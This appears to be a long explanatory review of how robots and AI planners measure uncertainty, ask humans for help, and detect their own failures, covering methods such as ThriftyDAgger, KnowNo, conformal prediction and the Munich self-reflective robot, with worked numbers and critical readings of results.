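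The proof treats each combination of situation and action separately. In a neural network, learning about one situation can change the evidence for another, so only tests can show whether the network's doubt rises in new situations. The method can also mistake chance for inexperience. According to the paper's proof, an action whose results are all equally likely keeps a doubt of 1 however often the robot tries it. If the model allowed only two results for the road where drivers brake half the time, that road would look as unfamiliar as the snow.

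### Trust along an imagined path

Each imagined step starts from the result of the step before, so one doubtful step makes all later ones doubtful. The Lucid World Model gives each step a *trust* τ, which is 1 when doubt is at its minimum of 0.01, and multiplies trust along the path:

$$\tau_k = \frac{1-u_k}{0.99}, \qquad C_n = \tau_1\tau_2\cdots\tau_n$$

Suppose the robot imagines a path of eight steps, with a doubt of 0.40 at the third and fourth steps and 0.01 at the others. Trust in the path is 1 for the first two steps, 0.61 at the third and 0.37 from the fourth on. Trust can't rise again when the path returns to familiar states. This addresses the problem that Berger and colleagues found, as long as doubt rises at the step where the path first goes wrong.

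During training, low trust shifts weight from the imagined rewards to a separate estimate of how good each state is. When the robot chooses between plans, it multiplies each imagined reward by the trust at that step, so a reward of 10 at the sixth step counts as 3.7, and a loss of 10 counts as a loss of 3.7. This makes the robot cautious about uncertain rewards, but it could also make it less careful about uncertain dangers. Subtracting a penalty instead would not make it less careful.

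### How well the evidence count worked

Wen and colleagues compared the method with 17 other signals of uncertainty on four world models, all in simulation. In one test, they opened a sealed door in a maze and checked whether each signal was higher in the new room than in the familiar parts. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| World model | Lucid doubt | Entropy | Best of the signals compared |
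|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A score below 0.5 means that the signal marked the new room as *more* familiar than the rest of the maze. The room had the same kind of walls in a new arrangement, so the predictions there were sharp. An ensemble of three separately trained DreamerV3 models scored 0.21.

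In a second test, the researchers replaced the actions in imagined paths with random ones. The Lucid doubt rose more than any of the 11 signals in that comparison in all 16 combinations of world model and task. The margin was small in one combination, where it rose by 15% and the runner-up by 14%.

They also recorded 20 consecutive falls of a simulated running cheetah. The doubt raised an alarm before each fall, typically four steps ahead, while the entropy of the same predictions raised none. Even if the falls were independent, 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 86%. The count also doesn't measure how often the alarm sounds when no fall follows.

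The navigation result comes from a single pair of runs in a simulated maze. After training, the researchers repainted the far half of a dead end without moving any walls. An agent that ignored its doubt went in, circled until step 262 and reached its goal at step 362. When the same agent was given a rule to turn round if its doubt stayed above a limit for three frames, it turned at step 24 and reached the goal at step 190. Across the two altered mazes, 143 of 145 such turns happened inside a changed room, so the doubt detected change reliably. However, the rule helped because the repainted area was a dead end, and it would have turned the agent away from the goal if the goal had been behind the new paint.

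The benefit was smaller in a broader test. Across 50 runs in Crafter, a simulated survival game, agents that used trust to choose between imagined futures died 3.80 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 4.08 for agents that did not.

The doubt is also not calibrated to the size of the error. As one model learned, its one-step prediction error fell by a factor of almost 25, but its doubt only halved, from 0.194 to 0.093.

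### Comparing views of an object

A robot can also be unsure of what it has already seen. A vision-language model, which describes images in words, might label a distant chimney a squirrel, and the robot would store the mistake in its memory. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) explains how UQ-DAAAM, a system from MIT, looks for such mistakes by comparing descriptions of the same object from different angles.

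The system describes each object from three views and turns each description into a vector. Descriptions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system lengthens a vector if the model assigned a low probability to the words in that description. The uncertainty score is the logarithm of the squared volume that the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, this is log(sin²θ), which is −1.66 for a cosine similarity of 0.9 and −0.09 for a similarity of 0.3.

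If the score is above a threshold, the system picks up to two more views from images the robot has already recorded, favouring those in which the object is large and central. Another language model then merges the descriptions. When later views did not settle whether a sculpture was a horse or a giraffe, the merged description kept both possibilities.

The extra views brought 92.3% of the flagged objects below the threshold. Science X's *Chimney or squirrel?*, a reprint of MIT's own article, describes this as resolving about 92% of the objects in the robot's surroundings, but the figure covers only the flagged objects. A lower score also doesn't mean that a description is correct, because under the published formula a third description can lower the score even if it disagrees with the first two. For example, if three equally confident descriptions have a pairwise similarity of 0.3, the score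 falls from −0.09 for two of them to −0.24 for all three.

The accuracy of answers about the scene is a better test. On recordings from a real outdoor driving dataset, accuracy rose from 71.1% without the extra views to 76.1% with them, while the best rival uncertainty signal reached 74.3%. The average error in locating objects fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres, but it rose from 53.5 to 58.9 metres on the longest recordings.

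Science X also reports a mathematical proof that the system picks the best views. The proof assumes that clearer views tend to reduce uncertainty more, which is plausible but can fail. A clearer view of a bicycle rack led the model to describe it as a phone booth with a sliding glass door. The uncertainty score fell slightly, from 0.891 to 0.822, and the system stored the wrong description in memory.

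## How can people teach a robot when to ask for help?

A person could have told the MIT robot that what it took for a phone booth was a bicycle rack. People can supply such answers one at a time, but a robot can also learn from those answers when to doubt itself. The training data come from times when people show the robot what to do, correct it or take the controls.

### What a takeover teaches

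In a *demonstration*, an owner might steer a delivery robot over a crossing by remote control. The software can compute what its own policy would have done and record every difference. In a *correction*, the robot drives while the owner watches and takes over if it is about to do something unacceptable. The takeover labels the robot's last action as bad, and its earlier actions count as acceptable because the owner did not intervene.

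Both kinds of label can be wrong. The owner may pass a lamp post on the left where the robot would have passed it on the right, even though either side would have been fine. The owner may also have stayed silent only because they were looking at a phone.

Demonstrations also leave gaps. A careful person never lets the robot slip half off the kerb, so a robot that ends up there through its own small errors has no recovery to imitate. In *interactive imitation learning*, the robot acts, a person takes over at some moments, and the robot retrains on what the person did. These takeovers fill the gap because they start where the robot got into trouble. In one version, HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and so has to watch all the time. In other versions, the robot can request a takeover.

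### Novelty and risk

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) explains that early methods differed in what triggered a request. SafeDAgger (2017) predicts how far the robot's action will differ from the supervisor's and hands over control if the gap is large. But even a small gap can matter when a robot arm holds a spoon near someone's mouth, while a large one can be harmless when the arm swings through empty air. EnsembleDAgger (2019) uses disagreement within an ensemble of models to detect *novelty*, or situations unlike those in the demonstrations. This misses situations that are familiar but hard, such as a kerb that the robot has failed to climb in 30 of 100 attempts.

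ThriftyDAgger asks for help if novelty or risk is too high. It measures novelty by how much actions vary across a bootstrapped ensemble of policies. Risk is 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is a learned estimate of the robot's chance of reaching its goal. Training sets *Q* to 1 at the goal and elsewhere moves it towards γ times its value at the next step, where γ is slightly less than 1.

This makes risk a rough score rather than a calibrated probability. If γ is 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in ten steps has a *Q* of 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.90, and a risk of 10%. At 50 steps from the goal its risk is 39%, even though success is still certain. Hoque and colleagues argue that the score only has to separate risky situations from the rest. They also rely on it only in familiar situations, because *Q* is a guess where the robot has no data, and have the robot ask for help in unfamiliar ones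 based on novelty alone.

The robot takes control back only when its own action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median for the situations it has visited. This is much stricter than the limit for asking for help. If the same limit applied to both, a robot near that limit could keep switching back and forth, like the car in Milton Keynes that changed its decision about once a metre.

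### A budget of requests

The supervisor chooses how often the robot may ask for help, for example in 1% of time steps, and the software calculates these limits from that rate. It sorts the novelty scores of all the situations the robot has visited and sets the novelty limit so that only the highest 1% exceed it. It sets the risk limit the same way. Because the 1% applies to novelty and risk separately, the total can approach 2%. In a simulated test with the 1% setting, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

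A budget makes the supervisor's workload easier to predict, but it ignores how much harm a failure would do. With a 1% budget, a robot will ask about roughly the riskiest 1% of its situations whether it fails often or almost never. The prediction also fails when conditions change. On the first day of snow, far more than 1% of situations might exceed the old limits.

In the simulated test, an arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each method started from 30 demonstrations, and the interactive methods then practised for 10,000 steps with a person available to help. LazyDAgger is a variant of SafeDAgger in which the person stays in control for longer after taking over.

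| Method | Takeovers per training attempt | Human actions per training attempt | Successes alone | Successes with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | none | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

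ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least often, but its interruptions lasted longest, so it also received the most teaching. That may explain part of its lead, but probably not all. A version without the novelty trigger received 35.1 human actions per attempt, far more than HG-DAgger, yet succeeded without help only 49 times in 100. The timing of the teaching seems to matter as well as the amount.

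The researchers also had a surgical robot lay a cable around four pegs, using only camera images. Without human help, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger and in 10 of 15 after training with HG-DAgger, a difference too small to show which method is better. It never succeeded when trained only to copy demonstrations.

### Rare dangers among ordinary labels

A novelty trigger works only if the robot can perceive that something is new. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) describe a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. If its software represents an ambulance as another large vehicle, the car will confidently keep driving when it should pull over. They call a perceived situation a *blind spot* if the robot's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks that way to the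 robot.

The labels for a single situation can contradict each other. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* gives the example of a car that acts acceptably beside a large vehicle nine times and unacceptably once, when the vehicle is an ambulance. A majority vote would label this situation safe. "Unacceptable" labels are rare in almost every situation, so a robot that learned from majority votes would eventually predict that everything is safe.

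Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead combined the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a method from crowdsourcing. It starts with a guess about which situations are blind spots and estimates how often blind spots and safe situations are each labeled "bad". It then uses these rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

For example, suppose 5% of situations are blind spots, and each label for a blind spot has a 10% chance of being bad. If the labels come from reliable corrections, safe situations never get bad labels, so a single bad label proves that a situation is a blind spot. Ten good labels are weaker evidence, lowering the probability only from 5% to 1.8%. If the labels come from demonstrations, harmless differences might give safe situations a bad label 2% of the time. Getting one bad label and nine good ones would then raise the probability only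 from 5% to 11%.

The next step is to train a classifier that also covers situations nobody has labelled. Blind spots are rare, so the researchers trained the classifier on extra copies of them, then adjusted its threshold so that it wouldn't flag too many situations. The classifier works only if the danger is associated with something the robot can perceive. A car that can't recognise ambulances might still learn to ask for help around vehicles of a certain size or colour.

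The researchers tested the method in two simple video games, with software acting as the supervisor. In one, a bird had to fly low near copper pipes but couldn't tell copper from steel. The table shows the results with a lenient supervisor, which objected only to serious mistakes.

| What the bird learned from | Reward | Steps in which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it never asked | −316 | 0% |
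| Nothing; it always asked | 13 | 100% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations, with every difference labelled bad | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, after the supervisor reviewed each difference | −373 | 5% |

Reviewing the demonstrations removed false alarms, but the bird did worse than if it had never asked for help. The supervisor always flew low near copper, so the demonstrations contained no examples of the danger higher up. The review correctly marked the bird's first small deviations as acceptable. Without the false alarms that had kept it away, the bird flew into the danger without asking. Corrections worked better because they showed where the bird's own policy led, though it still lost far more than a bird that always asked. Its threshold was set as if a missed danger and a needless question were equally bad, and a more cautious threshold would have suited a game with such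 heavy penalties.

Real supervisors miss things too. A driver may recognise the ambulance but overlook a cyclist the car has detected. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) studied how to learn the blind spots of both the person and the machine.

### Learning how much supervision to accept

A robot can have options between acting independently and asking for help. The competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues choose among the four levels of human involvement from the campus simulation. The planner treats "cross with approval" and "cross unsupervised" as separate actions, each with its own expected penalty. It estimates these penalties using a model of what its actions do and a model of how the person will respond. It learns the second model from the person's approvals, refusals and overrides.

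Suppose approving a crossing takes 1 unit of a person's time, watching the robot cross takes 0.5, and an override counts as 8 more because it disrupts the trip. If the person overrides the robot at 10% of crossings, watching averages 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.3 units, so the robot should ask for approval. If the rate falls to 4%, the average drops to 0.82 units and watching is better.

Designers can also limit the robot's choices. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* describes an *autonomy profile*, which lists the levels of autonomy allowed for each action in each situation. The robot's policy uses only those levels, even if another looks better. *Gated exploration* lets the robot try new levels while a person is there to respond. Basich and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about learning, the robot eventually settles on the best level for every situation, whatever it first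 believed about the person's responses. But which level counts as best depends on those responses, so a supervisor who keeps approving a dangerous crossing teaches the robot to use it.

### A pessimist with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved that an idealised agent can learn from a person and almost certainly never cause a new kind of disaster. The agent considers many models of the world and gives each a probability. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

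Suppose the agent has three models of an icy street, with probabilities of 70%, 27% and 3%. Crossing is worth 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 in these models, and waiting is worth 0.5 in all of them. If β is 0.6, the agent considers only the first model and crosses. If β is 0.95, it considers the first two. Crossing is worth only 0.4 in the worse of these, so the agent waits.

An agent like this might wait forever, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose. At each step it randomly draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy, according to its beliefs. It defers if following the mentor in that world would beat its own worst case by more than a random margin. Say the agent is sure the mentor would cross, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. In the first model, crossing is better by 0.4, which exceeds the margin 20% of the time. In the other models, crossing is worse than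 waiting. The agent draws the first model with probability 0.7, so it defers with probability 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. It also defers whenever its worst case is worth zero.

The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both among the candidates the agent considers, and that actual rewards never fall below some small positive amount. Three guarantees follow:

- In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor.
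- The probability that it defers approaches zero.
- For any event in a broad class that the designers choose in advance, a high enough β makes it as unlikely as they like that the agent will ever be the first to cause it. Either the mentor causes it first, or it never happens.

The agent defers less over time because it learns from deferring. Each time the mentor crosses, the agent sees the result and gives less probability to models that predicted something else. The models it still finds plausible come to predict the results of its own plans accurately, so its worst-case estimate approaches what it will actually get. If a plausible model still made the mentor's way look better, the agent would keep deferring and learn whether that model was right. Eventually, the mentor's advantage can no longer exceed the margin.

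The third guarantee works without anyone describing the disaster to the agent. One of the agent's models matches the real world until the event first happens, then predicts no reward ever again. Before the event, this model and the true model make the same predictions, so observations don't change their relative probability. If this model started with a thousandth of the true model's probability, a β above about 99.9% keeps it in the set, and the agent avoids the event. Once the mentor has caused the event, continued rewards refute the model and the protection ends.

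In the off-switch game, safety depended on a person recognising a bad action. Cohen and Hutter's mentor doesn't have to recognise bad actions, only to avoid disasters when acting. But nobody can run the full agent, because its calculations are intractable. The guarantee about deferral also holds only in the limit, so an engineer can't use it to predict how many questions the mentor will have to answer.

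### The robot that stops in Munich

Robots in use today need a method that takes much less computation. In November 2026 the Technical University of Munich announced a robot that stops when it is unsure and waits for a person. According to idw's *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a researcher then works through the movement with the robot, and the new data go into an *adapter*, a small addition to its vision-language-action model. The university says the method cuts the necessary training by up to 20%. Two papers led by Ralf Römer, who also led this project, describe methods that match the system's two parts, asking for help and learning from it.

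The first half is the measure of doubt. Many current robot models produce a movement by starting from random noise and reshaping it in small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and amount of the next change. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, train two copies of the model on the same data in different orders, then compare their velocities *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> at the same points *x*<sub>*s*</sub>:

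$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \frac{s}{1-s}\,\lVert v_1(x_s)-v_2(x_s)\rVert^2$$

Here *N* is the number of steps, and *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) towards 1 (the finished movement). A disagreement at *s* = 0.9 counts 81 times as much as an equal one at *s* = 0.1, because the movement is nearly finished by then. The full score averages over several random starts and over both copies' paths.

To decide which demonstrations to request, the software averages this score over each task's possible starting scenes. It then picks tasks at random, with probability proportional to the average raised to a power τ. If two tasks have average scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 75% of the requests with τ = 1 and 90% with τ = 2. Within a task, the software requests a demonstration from the starting scene where the robot is most uncertain. Always choosing the scene with the highest score overall could waste the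 person's time on a few odd scenes.

In simulation, the researchers requested 75 demonstrations in 15 rounds for ten long household tasks. The robot's success rate rose to 67.1%, compared with 54.6% when they chose scenes at random. It reached 50% after about 30 demonstrations, while random choice needed about 44. The paper reports a saving of at least 22% over other uncertainty scores, close to the figure in the announcement. The best of those scores reached a final success rate of 64.0%, and results varied by about 3 points between the three runs, so the advantage over it is less certain. Most of the gain came from choosing the right tasks, and choosing scenes within a task added little.

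The same score worked less well as a signal to stop. It detected 79% of failures during simulated attempts, but its overall accuracy was 67%. If a third of the attempts failed, as the final success rate suggests, these figures imply that it also raised an alarm in roughly 40% of the successful attempts, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would often stop unnecessarily.

Other researchers are looking for signals that are better or need less computation. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) repeats the Munich experiment with small add-ons that take less than a second to fit and don't need a second copy of the model. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot looks up similar demonstrations in a memory, and a trained predictor decides whether it should act or ask. This method balanced success and requests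 for help better than the entropy of the robot's actions did. It also did better than a measure of how closely the retrieved images resembled the current scene, so a similar-looking demonstration isn't enough to show that the robot knows what to do.

The second half of the Munich system helps the robot learn new tasks without losing earlier skills, which retraining the whole network can erase. In *CLARE*, Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze the existing network and train only new adapters added to its layers. Each task also gets small networks that learn to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal signals during that task. They reconstruct familiar signals more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the robot uses the adapter linked to the smallest error. When a new task arrives, a layer gets a new adapter only if the small networks for earlier tasks all produce unusually large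 errors, though at least one layer always gets one.

Using CLARE, a real robot arm learned five tasks in turn, including stacking bowls and closing a drawer. It then made ten attempts at each task and succeeded in 64% of them overall. An arm that retrained its whole network on a mixture of old and new data succeeded in 40%. But CLARE always selects an adapter, even if every reconstruction is poor, so it needs a separate measure of doubt to make the robot stop.

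### What requests do to people

Every request for help interrupts whatever else the person is doing. Hoque and colleagues measured this with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. When a robot asked for help, the participant had to stop playing and steer it.

| Method | Requests | Human actions | Robot successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
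| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants found 58% more pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger, though they had only about 31% more time for the game. Fewer interruptions may have helped them remember the cards. Participants also tried HG-DAgger, in which they had to watch all three robots and had no time for the game. They reported more frustration and mental effort with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, so constant watching and constant interruption were both unpleasant.

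A robot can also show its doubt without asking for help. Desai, Yanco and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, had people operate a robot whose reliability sometimes dropped, and asked about their trust during the run. Showing people the robot's confidence changed how they divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust in it. Early failures also reduced trust in a way that questionnaires after the run did not detect. A display of doubt may therefore direct people's attention to the right moments even if they report no change in trust.

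Angela Schoellig, who leads the Munich group, told idw that people who work with robots every day develop greater confidence in them and their safety. The announcement gives no measurements of this, and more confidence helps only if it is justified. At the detection rate from the Munich simulations, if 33 of 100 attempts failed, the robot would ask for help in about 26 of those and give no warning in the other seven. A supervisor who has learned to check on the robot only when it asks would probably miss all seven.

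## Can a robot's caution be set to keep mistakes below a chosen rate?

A supervisor who can't check every movement may want to choose an acceptable error rate, say 10%, and have the robot ask for help often enough to stay below it. *Conformal prediction* can do this by setting a threshold from held-out cases with known answers, and it works even if the robot's confidence is badly calibrated.

### Ninety-nine cases and a cut-off

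Suppose customers tell a delivery robot to leave parcels "by the door", and most houses have several doors. The robot's language model gives each door a confidence. Its engineers collect 99 past deliveries for which they know which door the customer meant. They score each delivery by one minus the model's confidence in the right door. To allow a 10% error rate, they take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every door to which the model gives at least 30% confidence.

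At the next house, the model might give the front door 50%, the back door 35% and the garage 15%. The front and back doors both pass, so the robot asks the customer to choose. If the model gives the front door 85%, no other door can pass, and the robot delivers there without asking.

To see why this works, add the new delivery's score to the other 99. If the new delivery comes from the same source as the rest, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the right door passes. In general, with *N* held-out cases and an allowed error rate ε, the cut-off is the *k*th smallest score, where

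$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

This argument holds even if the model is poor, but it requires the scores to be *exchangeable*. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as their joint distribution staying the same when they are shuffled. Scores from deliveries drawn at random from one town are exchangeable. If the 99 past deliveries went to cottages and the next one goes to a block of flats, the scores aren't exchangeable.

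Engineers need at least 19 cases to set a cut-off for a 5% error rate, 99 for 1%, and 9,999 for one in 10,000. With 19 cases, the cut-off for 5% is the highest score among them. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) set its alarm thresholds this way, using 19 successful runs of each task.

The 90% is also only an average. Any set of 99 cases may be unrepresentative, so the true rate varies from set to set, typically staying within about 3 points of 90%. The guarantee would hold even if the robot did much better at small houses than at large ones, just as an overall 90% did not show the difference between open and hidden crossings.

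### A planner that asks when two options remain

A kitchen robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may see a plastic bowl and a metal one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction to decide when such a robot should ask. In its system, KnowNo, a language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. Each option is labelled with a letter, and the model gives each letter a probability. Comparing single letters avoids a bias against long descriptions, which get lower probabilities because they contain more words. If exactly one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

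The researchers used 400 calibration cases. Labelling them took 1.5 hours for one-step tasks and about 4 hours for longer tasks. Because an unlucky set of cases could make the cut-off too lenient, they chose a stricter one that would meet the target for 99% of possible sets. With an allowed error rate of 15%, this requires calibrating at about 11%.

Longer tasks needed another change, because the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later, so the steps aren't exchangeable. KnowNo treats the whole task as one case and scores it by its worst step, the one where the model gave the right option the lowest probability. If the model gave the right options 90%, 40% and 75%, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The guarantee then covers the whole task.

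A simulated robot arm rearranged blocks and bowls after vague instructions, such as to move "a few blocks" or to put one "next to the green bowl". With a target of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than five other methods. On real robots, Ren and colleagues compared it with Simple Set, which adds options, starting with the most confident, until their total confidence passes a chosen level. They tuned Simple Set to produce as many right plans as KnowNo so they could compare how much help each needed.

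| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting attempts. These figures are from 2023, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. A robot using a current model would probably need less help.

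In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for plans but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the robot failed to carry out some of the right plans. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any plan, that the model's description of the scene is complete, and that the person always answers correctly.

When the researchers replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two answer letters whatever options they stood for, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67% with PaLM 2. At the extreme, a model that gave each of the five options a probability of 20% every time would meet any target error rate, because all five would always pass the threshold and the robot would always ask for help. A guaranteed error rate is therefore of little use for judging a robot unless its makers also report how often it asks.

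### Asking less, and asking for the right thing

Later systems try to reduce these requests. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) retrains the language model so that fewer wrong options pass. The software recalculates the cut-off during training. When the right option passes, the software adds a penalty equal to any amount by which the model's confidence in the strongest wrong option exceeds the cut-off. With a cut-off of 30%, the right option at 50% and the strongest wrong one at 40%, the penalty is 0.1. If the right option doesn't pass, this penalty is zero, and training focuses on getting the answer right. Engineers then calibrate the finished model as usual, so it keeps the guarantee. In a simulated grid world, the retrained planner asked for help less often than planners with ordinary retraining.

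Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out every plan. Their robot samples several possible movements, and a world model predicts the result of each. A vision-language model describes these results in words and compares them with the instruction. The options also include "none of the above". If one movement passes the cut-off, the robot performs it. If several pass, it asks a question, such as whether the person wanted the block on the left or the right. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to take over and learns from what they do. Distinguishing these two kinds of help is useful because answering a question takes a person far less effort than steering an arm. The method relies on the predicted results, however, and a world model can wrongly predict success.

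### Adjusting caution after every decision

A fixed cut-off can't follow a changing world. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust one setting continually as outcomes arrive. They proved that their prediction sets contain the right answer at the chosen rate over long periods, however the data change. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply a similar update directly to a robot's decisions. If a higher λ makes the robot bolder, the rule is

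$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t)$$

The target error rate is ε, the step size is η, and the loss ℓ is 1 after a mistake and 0 after a success. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.1, a mistake lowers λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and a success raises it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Nineteen successes therefore reverse the drop from one mistake, so λ stays level on average if the robot errs once in 20 decisions.

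Adding up the first *T* updates gives

$$\text{average loss} = \varepsilon + \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_{T+1}}{\eta\,T}$$

If λ has a floor, the last term has an upper limit that shrinks as *T* grows. For example, if λ starts 0.5 above its floor, the robot can err in at most 10% of its first 100 decisions and at most 5.5% of its first 1,000.

The guarantee from Lekeufack and colleagues holds only if the robot is "eventually safe", meaning that some setting makes it cautious enough to bring its average loss down to the target within a limited number of steps. A robot at the kerb meets this condition if it can always wait, but one in the middle of the road may have no safe setting. The rule therefore depends on an assumption about what the robot can do, though it needs none about how the data arise.

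A test of the rule used recordings of pedestrians at one busy crossing. The setting controlled how strongly a simulated robot avoided people, and the aim was to keep the robot at least 2 metres from the nearest person on average.

| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 24.7–26.7 s | yes | 0.79–0.80 m |
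| Conformal decision theory, smallest step | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m |
| Conformal decision theory, larger steps | 16.2–17.4 s | no | 1.12–1.27 m |
| Always very cautious | never arrived | no | 2.27 m |

Adaptive conformal inference widened its predictions after any wrong forecast, even about a pedestrian far away. The robot then found every path blocked and stood still, and people sometimes walked into it. Conformal decision theory responded only to people who came close to the robot, but it responded too slowly when its step size was too small. Even in the successful versions, the robot came well within 2 metres of someone, which was allowed because the target applied only to the average distance. The test used a single scene of recorded people, who couldn't step aside for the robot, so it is weak evidence about real crowds.

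### When one mistake is too many

The rule suits mistakes that are frequent but do little harm. In another simulation, it controlled the speed of a conveyor belt while a robot picked items from it, with a target of 5% failed grasps. Over 1,000 runs, the average failure rate stayed within the target, and the robot picked about as many items as it did when the belt ran at the right speed from the start.

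After a collision with a cyclist, a robot with a 5% target would be as bold as before once it had made 19 uneventful crossings. Even a robot that makes no mistakes keeps getting bolder until it makes some, because the rule reduces its caution after every success. With a target of one in 10,000, it takes 9,999 successes to undo one mistake, but the guarantee may then take many more crossings to bring the collision rate close to the target. With the same start and step size as before, the robot could have ten collisions in its first 50,000 crossings, twice the target rate.

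A better approach is to count near misses. If a collision has a loss of 1 and a close pass has a loss of 0.2, a close pass lowers λ by 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.015, so the robot becomes more careful before it hits anyone. Engineers can also cap λ at the threshold justified by how bad a failure would be, so that a run of good luck can't raise it too far. The cap doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it can only make the robot more cautious.

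### Alarms during a task

A robot arm may start a task well and go wrong halfway, so it also needs a threshold for stopping. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successful runs. A network gives higher scores to camera images and arm positions unlike those in the successful runs. The threshold at each moment is the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin. The software sets the margin so that no more than 5% of new successful runs should ever cross the threshold.

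Each detector was rated by its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successes for which it raised no alarm. A detector that always or never raises an alarm gets 50%. The best detectors averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. On average, they raised alarms before a successful run would have ended. An earlier method, STAC, which compares many predicted movements at every step, usually raised its alarms later than that and took about 40 times as long to compute.

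The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To limit missed failures, engineers could calibrate on failed runs instead. With 19 failed runs, a threshold set at the lowest of their peak scores would miss at most 5% of new failures drawn from the same mix. But that threshold might also stop many good runs, and Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting failures because there are so many ways to fail.

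*SAFE* (2025) does learn from failures, and aims to detect them in tasks it was not trained on. A small network reads the internal signals of a vision-language-action model and estimates whether the attempt is failing. In simulation, the better of its two versions reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best competing method. On a real arm, it scored 0.87 on tasks like those in its training data but only 0.64 on new ones. The paper suggests that failures in the more varied real tasks had less in common.

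Papers on newer monitors report better figures. *OGAM* (2026), which tracks which objects a network's attention falls on, detected 87% to 100% of failures across four robot models and stopped only 3% to 5% of successful attempts. For one model, it stopped 3 of 63 successful attempts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%, and the paper says its rates don't establish a bound. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks for lack of progress. Together they detected every failure in the paper's tests and raised false alarms in 13% of successful attempts.

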